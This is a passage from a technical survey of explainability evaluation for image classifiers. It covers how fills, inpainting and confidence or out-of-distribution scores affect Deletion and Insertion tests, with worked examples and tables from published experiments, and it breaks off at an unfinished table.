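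For this model, the Deletion score is the sum of the outputs after each step. With $d$ features, a feature hidden at step $i$ stays hidden for $d - i + 1$ of those outputs. If the fill is zero, hiding feature $j$ at step $i$ lowers the sum by $(d-i+1)\,w_j x_j$, so the sum is smallest when features are hidden in decreasing order of $w_j x_j$. This gives the first proposition, that Occlusion, RISE, Gradient-Input and Integrated Gradients are optimal.

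The second proposition concerns a fill that adds random noise $\xi$ to the feature instead of replacing it. The output then changes on average by $w_j\,\mathbb{E}[\xi]$. This change doesn't depend on the value $x_j$, so only the weights determine the best order.

Take $w = (1, 3)$, $x = (4, 1)$ and $b = 0$, so that the intact output is 7. The contributions $w_i x_i$ are 4 and 3, which puts feature 1 first. The weights put feature 2 first. The two fills give these Deletion scores, where lower is better:

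| Fill | Feature 1 hidden first | Feature 2 hidden first |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 + 0 = 3 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Added noise with mean −0.5 | 6.5 + 5 = 11.5 | 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 |

With the zero fill, Occlusion wins, and with the noise, Saliency does. The model, the input and both maps are the same throughout.

The best order for hiding pixels depends on the sign of the noise's mean. Under the proposition, which uses noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the largest weights should be hidden first. But that noise has a mean of +0.5, which raises this model's output, so hiding the smallest weight first gives the lowest score (16.5, against 17.5). The proposition's order holds for noise that lowers the output, as in the table. With either sign, the pixel values no longer affect the order, so the best order still depends on the fill.

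Neither map is wrong, because Occlusion measures what a feature contributes compared with zero, while Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in that feature. The fill chosen for Deletion determines which of these the test measures. A corollary extends this result to Insertion.

### Where Insertion gets its score

On ResNet-50, however, Insertion ranked the methods in much the same order whatever the fill. This stability is not clearly an advantage, because 80% of Insertion's score came from strongly OOD images, whereas 80% of Deletion's came from images still fairly close to the training data. Picard and colleagues measured how OOD each intermediate image was by its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features (a 1-nearest-neighbour score).

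The difference comes from where each test starts. Deletion starts with the intact photograph, and most of the area under its curve accumulates before the output has fallen. Insertion starts with an image that is all fill and adds pixels to it. Picard's group argue that Insertion therefore favours whichever maps bring the image closest to resembling the training data in the fewest steps, and that this would explain the stable ranking. This is plausible, but they didn't isolate the effect, and the Insertion ranking was less stable on the vision transformer.

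An image made entirely of fill should contain no evidence for any class. When Picard's group gave a ResNet-50 eight such images, each made from a different fill, it predicted a class with high confidence for most of them. This helps explain the unstable Deletion rankings and suggests that filtering by confidence may miss some artefacts.

### A fill optimised for one network

Picard and colleagues conclude that what counts as an empty image depends on the network, so they compute a separate fill for each one. They look for an image that produces zero activation in the penultimate layer, leaving only the constant terms of the last layer to determine the output. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude and a phase, which says where its peaks fall. To keep the result reasonably natural, they fix the magnitudes $r$ at their average over the dataset and adjust only the phases $\varphi$:

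$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its penultimate layer. The resulting images vary greatly with the architecture and the training recipe.

Picard's group compared this optimised fill with the standard ones by how far the logits fall and by the 1-nearest-neighbour score. Among the standard fills, those that removed more information also made the images more OOD. The optimised fill had a better trade-off, removing information more efficiently while staying closer to the training data.

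Both measures favour this fill almost by construction. Zero activations guarantee that little but the constant terms reaches the logits. They also limit the nearest-neighbour distance, as Picard's group point out, because the distance from zero to the nearest training image can't exceed the length of the shortest training feature vector. So the fill can score well without resembling a photograph. These guarantees apply only to an image made entirely of fill, and an image that is half photograph and half fill still has a seam. The fill does achieve a better trade-off on these measures, but that doesn't show that the new Deletion rankings are more correct. The method also needs access to the network's internals, and comparing two networks now means comparing two fills.

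### Painting in plausible content

The main alternative is to let a generative model, an inpainter, paint something plausible into the gap. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, start from the ideal prediction $v$ that defines the evidence effect and approximate its average with samples from an inpainter $G$:

$$v \approx \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim p_G(\cdot \mid x_{\text{visible}})}\left[f(x_{\text{visible}}, \hat{x})\right]$$

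FIDO gives each cell of a coarse grid a probability of staying visible. It samples masks from these probabilities, inpaints the hidden cells and runs the classifier on the result. It then adjusts the probabilities to keep the target class's score high while showing as little of the image as possible. The final probabilities form the attribution map, which takes about a minute to compute on a graphics processor.

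Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six fills on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the map's important pixels overlaps too little with the box that people drew around the object. The saliency metric crops the image to the map's box, enlarges the crop and rewards a small box that the network still classifies correctly. Lower is better for both:

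| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder (a weaker generative model) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Contextual Attention GAN (the strongest inpainter) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The strongest inpainter ranked first on the saliency metric but last on localisation. Chang's group explain that its maps pick out small decisive details, so the boxes around them are too small to match the whole object. This explanation is reasonable, because localisation measures how well a map finds the object, not whether it shows what the network uses. Even placing a box in the centre of every image, regardless of content, gave a localisation error of only 46.9%.

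Agarwal and Nguyen put a similar inpainter into three existing methods and left the rest of each method unchanged. The third, MP2, is their simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's search for a small mask that destroys the prediction. The results on 2,000 ImageNet photographs improved on every measure, though sometimes only slightly. Each cell shows the original fill first and the inpainter second, and lower is better:

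| Measure | Sliding patch (grey) | LIME (grey) | MP2 (blur) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error | 41.9% → 38.95% | 28.05% → 26.55% | 24.4% → 24.03% |
| Deletion | 0.1996 → 0.1769 | 0.1355 → 0.1171 | 0.1530 → 0.1311 |
| Saliency metric | 0.3774 → 0.3122 | 0.1191 → 0.1159 | 0.0890 → 0.0540 |

The Deletion row should be read with caution, because that test sets pixels to zero and has all the problems described above. Two other results are more informative about the artefact. With LIME's grey superpixels, the classifier gave about 20.5% of the masked images one of three labels, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom), while the labels of the inpainted versions were spread almost uniformly. When a 53×53 patch lay entirely outside the object's box, a grey patch changed the target-class probability by 0.09 on average and an inpainted one by 0.04. Some of that change may be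 a real effect of the background, but the background was the same in both cases.

LIME maps also agreed better across random seeds with inpainting than with grey fill, although grey fill often gave more consistent maps for birds and medium-sized objects.

The two groups judge a fill by opposite standards. Chang's group masked random pixels in 1,000 images and counted a high target-class probability after inpainting as a success. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the whole bird in 1,000 photographs and counted low accuracy as a success. Inception-v3 recognised 92.3% of the intact birds. When the birds were covered, it recognised 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after filling with noise. A good conditional fill should do well on both tests, because scattered gaps leave enough of an object to infer the rest, while a gap that covers the whole object does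 not.

### When the inpainter restores the evidence

The main difficulty is that an inpainter can restore what the occlusion was meant to hide, as one of Agarwal and Nguyen's pictures shows. ResNet-50 classifies a photograph of a freight car with a probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car lowers this to 0.391. When the inpainter fills the same region instead, it completes the car, and the probability rises to 0.840.

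This is close to the right answer by the definition of the evidence effect, because the rest of the car already implied what was behind the patch, so hiding the patch removed almost no information. But a user who wants to know which pixels the network relies on gets a low score for that part of the car, and probably for every other part in turn. This is the same problem as with the dog's two ears, and a better inpainter makes it worse. Larger masks help because they leave the inpainter less to infer from.

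Picard and colleagues illustrate the objection with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution map points to the snow, so Deletion removes the snow first. Because the gap is surrounded by snow, the inpainter fills it with more snow. The prediction doesn't change, so the correct map gets a bad score. If the mask covers the dog instead, the inpainter may fill that gap with snow too, adding to the evidence for a husky. Inpainting is therefore least reliable for finding a classifier's reliance on background, which is a common reason for wanting an explanation.

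The inpainted image may also still be OOD. Inpainters learn to fill certain kinds of gap, but FIDO's objective often keeps the object and leaves the inpainter to generate the entire background. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried this on bird photographs, the generated backgrounds contained feathers and beaks. They recommend masks that remove the object, which is closer to what the inpainter learned to do. Chang's group had chosen to keep the object because searching for a region to remove gave them more artefacts. With 999 wrong classes available, it is easy to find a small change that raises the score of one of them.

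Finally, inpainting makes the explanation depend on a second model. Picard's group show two attribution maps for one image, one structured and the other apparently random. A diffusion model reconstructed much the same picture from both masks, so the maps would get similar Deletion scores. The inpainter can also introduce a new object. As Blücher and colleagues note, natural-looking content usually belongs to some class, so it can pull the prediction towards that class. They suggest averaging over several samples, which the formula for $v$ requires anyway, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of samples.

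### What diffusion models have changed

The inpainters in these early experiments were mostly GANs. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, now produce more convincing fills, and a text prompt can steer them. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) use Stable Diffusion to test attribution maps in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. They inpaint the highest-scoring 10% to 50% of the image, using the classifier's second choice as the prompt. The test counts as a success only if the prediction switches to that class, so a switch to an artefact class such as "jigsaw puzzle" no longer counts.

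Cohen and colleagues measured how far attribution methods scored above a random map, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ResNet-50, the gap was 0.49 with their inpainting test, 0.43 with blur and 0.22 with the mean colour. On a vision transformer, blur and the mean colour did about as well as inpainting. The older fills ranked SmoothGrad first on convolutional networks, while inpainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method. They suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps had benefited from artefacts.

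This test adds evidence for a rival class, so it no longer measures what happens when evidence disappears. It also has practical limits. Stable Diffusion could draw only 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes well enough for ResNet-50 to recognise them. Masks of scattered single pixels are themselves OOD for the inpainter, and when more than half the image is masked, the inpainter often just adds another object.

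*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that detects harbour seals in drone photographs. Painting ice or water over the seals removed all detections in 36 of 44 images, which is good evidence that the detector responds to the animals. Replacing seals with boats worked less well. Only 20 attempts produced a plausible boat, and the detector labelled half of those boats as seals. The researchers infer that the detector confuses the textures and contours of boats and seals. But the masks followed the outline of each seal, so a boat painted inside one may have been seal-shaped. In one case, the detector found nothing in one replacement but reported a detection with a confidence of 0.45 in another that looked similar.

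In medicine, the user sometimes knows what the fill must not contain. *IBO* (2024) describes a diffusion model that paints non-cancerous tissue into microscope images, which should stop the cancer from reappearing in the gap. Using this fill produced a ranking of explanation methods closer to a reference ranking than other fills did, although the reference was based on overlap scores, not on knowledge of how the classifier works. Even careful edits need checking, and Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, discard edited images if the removal failed or left conspicuous artefacts.

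Better image quality brings the fill closer to the conditional distribution, but a perfect sample from that distribution would still complete the freight car and repaint the snow. Computing time is an easier problem to solve. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) reports a diffusion method that needs 24 times fewer network evaluations than RePaint, an earlier diffusion inpainter. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a rate of 50,000 images in five days for Stable Diffusion on one A100 graphics processor, and expect newer models to be far faster. At the cited rate, the 8,000 masked images needed for a single RISE map of ResNet-50 would take about 19 hours. Agarwal and Nguyen's older inpainter, at 0.2 seconds per image, would take 27 minutes.

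Some compromises need less computation. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) fills each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. On the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, a network trained to spot the filled pixels did much worse with this fill than with a fixed colour, so less of the mask's shape remained visible. A method that needs thousands of masked images per map will often have to use this kind of fill or a cruder one, and some of the resulting images will be much further from the training data than others.

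## What confidence says about a masked image

Confidence detects unfamiliar inputs fairly well, but most of the evidence comes from complete images of the wrong kind, such as indoor scenes shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. A masked image is part familiar photograph and part fill, and the mask may also hide the object needed to classify it.

### The case for confidence as a detector

The detector is based on the idea that an unfamiliar image rarely contains all the features that push one logit far above the others, so the classifier's highest probability should be lower. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this in 2016 with networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They mixed each test set with images from other sources and tried to separate the two groups using only the maximum probability.

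They measured success with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of in-distribution images that pass against the share of OOD images that pass. The area under it equals the probability that a random in-distribution image gets a higher score than a random OOD image. A coin flip gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. These are some of their results:

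| Training data | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Mean confidence on the unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |

The last column shows why they warn against reading softmax values as confidence. The MNIST network gave its top prediction an average probability of 91% on noise, which contains no digit. The softmax function uses exponentials, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in the probabilities, and an even split between classes is rare. Detection still worked because real digits scored even higher. A confidence of 0.9 therefore means little unless it is compared with the same classifier's confidence on ordinary images.

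Later results were less favourable. *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested the same score against six sets of unfamiliar images. With one type of network, the average AUROC was 91% for CIFAR-10, 75% for CIFAR-100 and 74% for STL-10, a set of larger photographs. With another type, it was 50% for STL-10, no better than chance. The score can also filter poorly when its AUROC is high. For CIFAR-10 against photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was 92%, but the threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also let through 48% of the house numbers.

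Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score to find ordinary mistakes, and it separated correct from incorrect classifications on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 93%. The misclassified test images had a mean confidence of 80%, slightly higher than the noise. It is convenient for a safety system that confidence drops for both errors and out-of-distribution inputs, but this is a problem for masked images. Hiding part of an object makes it harder to classify, and that lowers confidence even when the image is familiar.

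### Low confidence as a fair answer

Suppose a mask hides a dog and leaves only the lawn around it. If 30% of all natural images with that lawn show a dog, 25% a rabbit, 25% a football and 20% a lawnmower, and the classifier recognises each with near certainty, the ideal prediction for the masked image gives the four classes roughly these probabilities, so the highest is about 0.3. Confidence is low because the visible pixels don't determine which object is hidden, not because of an artefact. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would still discard the image.

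Confidence therefore depends on two things that vary separately, namely how much evidence the mask leaves and how strong the artefact is:

| Evidence | Artefact | Example | Likely confidence | What a confidence filter does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Weak | Only the dog is visible, on a plain fill | High | Keeps a useful image |
| Removed | Weak | A natural-looking fill covers the dog | Low | Discards a useful image |
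| Kept | Strong | A brain scan with a visible tumour gets the label "healthy" | Low or high | Keeps or discards a misleading image |
| Removed | Strong | A grid of black squares gets the label "crossword puzzle" | Low or high | Keeps or discards a misleading image |

High confidence fits three of the four rows, and so does low confidence.

A strong artefact can go either way because it first competes with the correct class and then overtakes it. Take the invented classifier with logits of 5 for "dog", 3 for "tennis ball" and 1 for "crossword puzzle", and let a fill raise only the last of these:

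| "Crossword puzzle" logit | Probability of "dog" | Confidence | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | Dog |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | Dog |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | Tie |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.71 | Crossword puzzle |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Crossword puzzle |

The probability of "dog" falls steadily as the artefact grows, while confidence falls and then recovers. A filter with a threshold of 0.6 would discard only the middle image and keep the one with the largest artefact.

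In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) report measurements for the two rows with a weak artefact. They trained a second network to draw, for each of 20 classes, a mask that leaves only the pixels relevant to that class. On test photographs containing a dog, the classifier VGG-16 gave "dog" an average probability of 58.0% without a mask and 57.6% with the dog mask. With the masks for "bottle", "car", "cat" or "person", which should leave little of the dog visible, the probability was between 4.6% and 5.9%, close to the 5% that an even split over 20 classes would give. They describe the classifier as completely uncertain in these cases, which is reasonable if the mask has removed the dog.

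These are target-class probabilities, not confidence. A classifier that gave 5% to "dog" could also give 90% to "sofa". The other four classes in the experiment also got 9% at most when the wrong mask covered their images, so the masks probably don't push the output towards any of those five. They could still push it towards one of the remaining 15. The researchers also trained the mask network to make the classifier's output as even as possible once the object was hidden. Their result shows that masks with this effect exist, but a random mask may behave differently.

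The strength of the artefact can vary a lot with the type of occlusion. *OASIC* (2026), which studies fine-grained classification under occlusion, found that textured occlusions reduced accuracy far more than uniform grey ones. If the two kinds covered comparable areas, they removed about the same amount of evidence, and most of the difference came from how the occlusion looked.

The right answer to a masked image is rarely clear, but *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) presents a test in which it is. In each test image, the visible parts of an object identify exactly one class, and at least one part is decisive, meaning that two or more classes remain possible without it. The experimenters paint a decisive part grey before any model receives the image, so the correct response is to withhold an answer. Models without a formal guarantee have to rely on a confidence filter, answering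 only when their confidence is above the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate on validation images to 1% or less.

The paper illustrates a failure with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the parts of an object and then derives the class from them. In 56 of 2,100 images, this model predicted a wrong class, while the paper's own method reported the grey part as missing, identified the other four parts correctly and gave no answer. The 56 counts only images that met all of these conditions, so it is not an error rate for either method.

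### Networks that are confident on 5% of the pixels

The best-known evidence that high confidence can survive extreme masking comes from Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They looked for sufficient subsets, small sets of pixels that keep the probability of the predicted class above a threshold $\tau$ when everything else is masked:

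$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

$x_S$ is the image with only the pixels in $S$ visible and the mean colour everywhere else. The search for such a set starts with the whole image. At each step, it tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, then permanently masks the one whose loss lowers the probability least, until no pixels remain. The pixels masked last sustain the prediction best. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the full search takes about half a million runs of the network. For the much larger ImageNet photographs, Carter and colleagues used the network's gradients to choose many pixels at a time.

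With $\tau$ at 0.99, the average subset on CIFAR-10 contained less than 5% of the image. Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5% of every test image, about 51 pixels, and compared these images with the originals. The networks had only trained on whole images:

| Network | Accuracy, whole image | Accuracy, selected 5% | Accuracy, random 5% | Mean rise in confidence, selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
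| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 9.98% | 0.035 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 10.08% | 0.016 |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 10.02% | 0.012 |

All three networks were slightly more confident, on average, on the 51 pixels than on the whole photograph. The increases are small relative to their standard deviations (0.107, 0.094 and 0.074), so individual images varied widely. Even an unchanged average would be a serious problem for a filter, because almost any threshold that lets the original photographs through would also pass these images, which are 95% fill.

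People could rarely recognise images from the same pixels. Four participants classified 100 images that the networks had recognised with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels visible, they were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people shown whole CIFAR-10 images. Carter and colleagues suspect that participants did better than chance because of colour, since a few blue pixels suggest a plane, a ship or a bird.

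The network Inception v3 needed an average of 9.14% of an ImageNet image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the edges of the photograph. They traced the plate and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and consisted of sky for a traffic light.

High confidence after masking does not show that the original prediction was correct. On CIFAR-10, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones at every threshold, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images before masking. One would expect the opposite, because when confidence starts lower, less masking should be needed to push it below the threshold.

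Carter and colleagues chose each set of pixels because it kept the probability high, so the experiment shows that a heavily masked image can pass a confidence filter, but it doesn't show how often a randomly masked one does. For the random subsets, they report only accuracy, which isn't enough to work out confidence. On ten equally common classes, a network scores 10% whether it spreads its probability evenly over all of them or answers "frog" with 99% confidence every time.

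The second limit is that high confidence on the selected pixels isn't simply an artefact. When Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels, the networks reached 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. Pixels selected with one architecture also worked for training another. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4% after training on 10% of the pixels, compared with about 77% for an ordinary version on whole images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels carry real statistical patterns of the datasets that people don't recognise.

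This argument has a weak point, because the choice of pixels depends on the first network's prediction. A new network could learn which arrangement of pixels the search tends to leave for each class, and so infer that prediction from the pixels' positions as well as their colours. Random subsets can't reveal the prediction this way. Networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels were still right 50% to 54% of the time, so 51 scattered pixels hold useful evidence. A network trained on whole images performs only at chance on them.

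The confidence these pixels sustain is also specific to one network. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of the images reduced to the pixels it had selected. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, classified 25.8% of them correctly, and the other two architectures 29.2% and 27.5%. Hase and colleagues' objection about random seeds is especially strong here, because two networks that agree on nearly every photograph can disagree on most of the masked copies. A filter based on one network's confidence would therefore pass images that a filter based on the other's would probably reject.

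### Backgrounds that keep confidence high

A more ordinary reason for high confidence is that the visible background may contain evidence, as with the panda's bamboo. Kim and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-100 classes that were not in its training data. It labelled pictures of the sea as "ship" with an average confidence of about 0.6, and pictures of mountains as "airplane" with about 0.4. An even split across the ten classes would give 0.1. Confidence was high for the unfamiliar classes whose backgrounds resembled those of a familiar class.

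When a good inpainter removes a ship, what remains is close to a picture of the sea. Kim and colleagues went on to make such images by erasing the regions most responsible for the class and filling them in to match the surroundings. They used the images to train a separate OOD detector and didn't report how confident the original classifier was on them, but they measured how far the images lay from the training data in the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, the distance was 74 with the region erased and 64 after inpainting, so the inpainted images were closer to the training set and probably harder to recognise as unfamiliar.

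*Corner Cases* (2025) reports a similar result for ImageNet. After the researchers removed objects with an inpainter, the backgrounds still contained cues that helped a model predict the objects' labels. The researchers had enlarged each mask beforehand to avoid leaving traces of the object's edge.

Whether high confidence is a mistake in such cases depends on what the confidence is used for. The network has learned that images of the sea usually contain ships, and an attribution map that omits this would be wrong. If a mask removes the ship and the network still predicts "ship" with a probability of 0.6, the small drop is part of the evidence effect, so a filter should keep the image. But the same 0.6 would mislead anyone using confidence to check whether the image still contains the object.

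### High confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, in one sense, a ReLU network's confidence rises as images become stranger. The only non-linear steps in a ReLU network are simple operations such as replacing negative values with zero. Most of the convolutional networks in this field are ReLU networks.

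The proof has three steps. Such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $z(x) = Vx + a$. If one takes an input $x$ and multiplies it by a growing factor $\alpha$, it can cross only finitely many regions and must eventually stay in one. From then on, the differences between the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax turns a growing difference into a probability that approaches 1:

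$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

For example, if three logits are $0.2\alpha$, $0.1\alpha$ and 0, the highest probability is 0.37 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.67 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 100$. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical rows in $V$, and identical rows are very unlikely in a trained network. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way of softening probabilities, doesn't help, because a larger $\alpha$ cancels out the division.

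Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because their brightness has a limited range. It applies even less to masking. A black fill sets pixels to zero, and so does a mean-colour fill once the inputs have been normalised. Both make the input smaller rather than larger. The theorem doesn't explain the crossword puzzles, but it does refute the general assumption that distance from the training data must lower confidence.

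The experiments in the same paper are more relevant, because some of them use valid images. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then clipped every pixel back to the normal range. For CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor was 8.1, so clipping left about 88% of the pixel values at full brightness. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these clipped images.

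The experimenters also tested noise with a little more structure, blurred and then stretched to full contrast. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.949 on real test images and 0.825 on this noise. The AUROC was 83%, well below the 97% that Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained for plain Gaussian noise with a different network. At the threshold that kept 95% of the real images, 82% of the noise images passed too. When the experimenters altered each noise image to raise the network's confidence, the average reached 1.000 and the AUROC fell to 3.5%, which means the network was almost always more confident about a noise image than about a real one.

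Randomly drawn masks rarely produce altered noise of this kind, but some explanation methods, such as Fong and Vedaldi's method and FIDO, search for a mask with a particular effect on the output. A search that rewards a high class probability may produce such images, and a confidence filter would not remove them because the classifier's confidence in them is high.

Training can remove some of this overconfidence. After Hein and colleagues trained the network to give even probabilities on noise, its mean confidence on noise dropped to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, but its mean confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100 stayed at 0.764. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class of a particular design rules out the limit in the theorem. This guarantee applies to inputs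 very far from the training data, and a photograph with half its pixels replaced may not be that far away.

### Confidence as more of the image disappears

The most useful evidence about a confidence filter would be a plot of average confidence against the fraction of the image hidden, for common fills and current networks, but such measurements are hard to find. The accuracy and class-entropy curves from Jain and colleagues show which labels a network chooses, but not the probability it assigns to them. Picard and colleagues found high confidence for most of their images made entirely of fill, which gives the fully hidden end of the curve for one network.

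Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) made the closest recent measurement in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*. They set a growing share of the pixels in 5,000 ImageNet photographs to zero and measured calibration error, the mismatch between the predicted probabilities and how often those predictions are right. They tested three networks: DenseNet, which is convolutional, a vision transformer, and SigLIP, which matches images to text. For all three, the error tended to rise with the share of pixels hidden. The improvements they report from a correction imply uncorrected peaks of roughly 0.35, 0.26 and 0.20.

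Their measure doesn't show whether the probabilities were too high or too low, so it can't replace the missing plot. It does give a reason not to use one threshold for all masks. If the link between probability and accuracy changes with the fraction hidden, a confidence of 0.7 corresponds to a different accuracy when a tenth of the image is missing than when two thirds is. For a similar reason, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting their correction separately for each level of masking.

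*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) measured confidence directly, though for a different task. It tested three object detectors, which look for a named object and draw a box around it, in scenes where other objects increasingly blocked the target. The detector's score correlated with the visible share of the target at 0.45 for OWLv2, 0.25 for SAM 3 and 0.00 for Grounding DINO. Under heavy occlusion, almost none of any detector's confident detections landed on the target. Grounding DINO located the target poorly even when it was fully visible, because its box tended to enclose the whole cluster of objects. The obstructions were ordinary objects rather than artificial fills, so the numbers don't apply to masked images, but the results show how much the link between confidence and visible evidence can differ between models.

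Even a complete plot for image classifiers would be hard to interpret, because hiding each additional region both removes evidence and adds fill. Applying several fills to the same mask would be more informative, since the lost evidence would be nearly constant and any difference in confidence must come mostly from the fill. Blücher and colleagues compared fills this way using the probability of the original class. Repeating the experiment with the maximum probability would show how much of the classifier's confidence on a masked image comes from the fill.

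## Other detectors of out-of-distribution images

Confidence depends only on the differences between the logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a confidence filter misses any effect of masking that shifts all the logits equally. Other detectors use the overall level of the logits, the activations inside the network, or how the output responds to a small change in the image.

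### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that comes straight from the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1. The largest logit dominates the sum, so $-E(x)$ is a smoothed version of that logit. Familiar images should have low energy, so a filter keeps an image when $-E(x)$ is above a threshold. The score needs no training data and no second run of the network.

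With $T = 1$, its relation to confidence is

$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = \max_k z_k(x) + E(x)$$

Adding the same amount to every logit raises one of the two terms on the right and lowers the other equally, so the energy changes but the confidence does not. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

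Across six sets of unfamiliar images, the confidence threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also let through 51% of the unfamiliar ones. The equivalent energy threshold let through 33%. Using energy instead of confidence raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and lowered it for textures and house numbers.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training images. However, the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding a constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its loss. This may be one reason the energy score works much better on some networks than on others. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) measured an AUROC for energy on ImageNet of 84% with ResNet-50, 72% with a vision transformer and 59% with ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional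 network.

### Distances in feature space

A second group of detectors compares a masked image with the training images inside the network. Let $h(x)$ be the features of an image, meaning the activations of one hidden layer, usually averaged over positions so that each channel gives one number. The Mahalanobis score measures how far these features lie from the nearest class mean:

$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

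Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Its inverse gives less weight to deviations in directions where training images differ a lot. Some versions use one $\Sigma$ for all classes, while *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) computes one per class. Either way, the method needs labelled training images and a choice of layer.

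The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Deep-kNN drops that assumption. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it, the score uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training feature, $h_{(k)}$:

$$s(x) = -\lVert h(x) - h_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

Picard and colleagues used this distance with $k = 1$ to compare fills. It needs no labels, but it needs the features of the whole training set. For ImageNet, that means storing and searching 1.28 million vectors (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026, *TriScore*). An exhaustive search for the 8,000 masked images used to make one RISE map would take about ten billion distance calculations.

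A small invented example shows what these scores can add. Suppose the last layer of a classifier receives two features, $a$ and $b$, and computes the logits $b + 2a$ for "dog", $b$ for "tennis ball" and $b - 2a$ for "crossword puzzle". Training photographs of dogs have an average $a$ of 1 and an average $b$ of 4, with a variance of 1 in $b$ and no correlation between the two. Here are two masked copies of a dog photograph:

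| Masked copy | $a$, $b$ | Logits | Confidence | Negative energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance to dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
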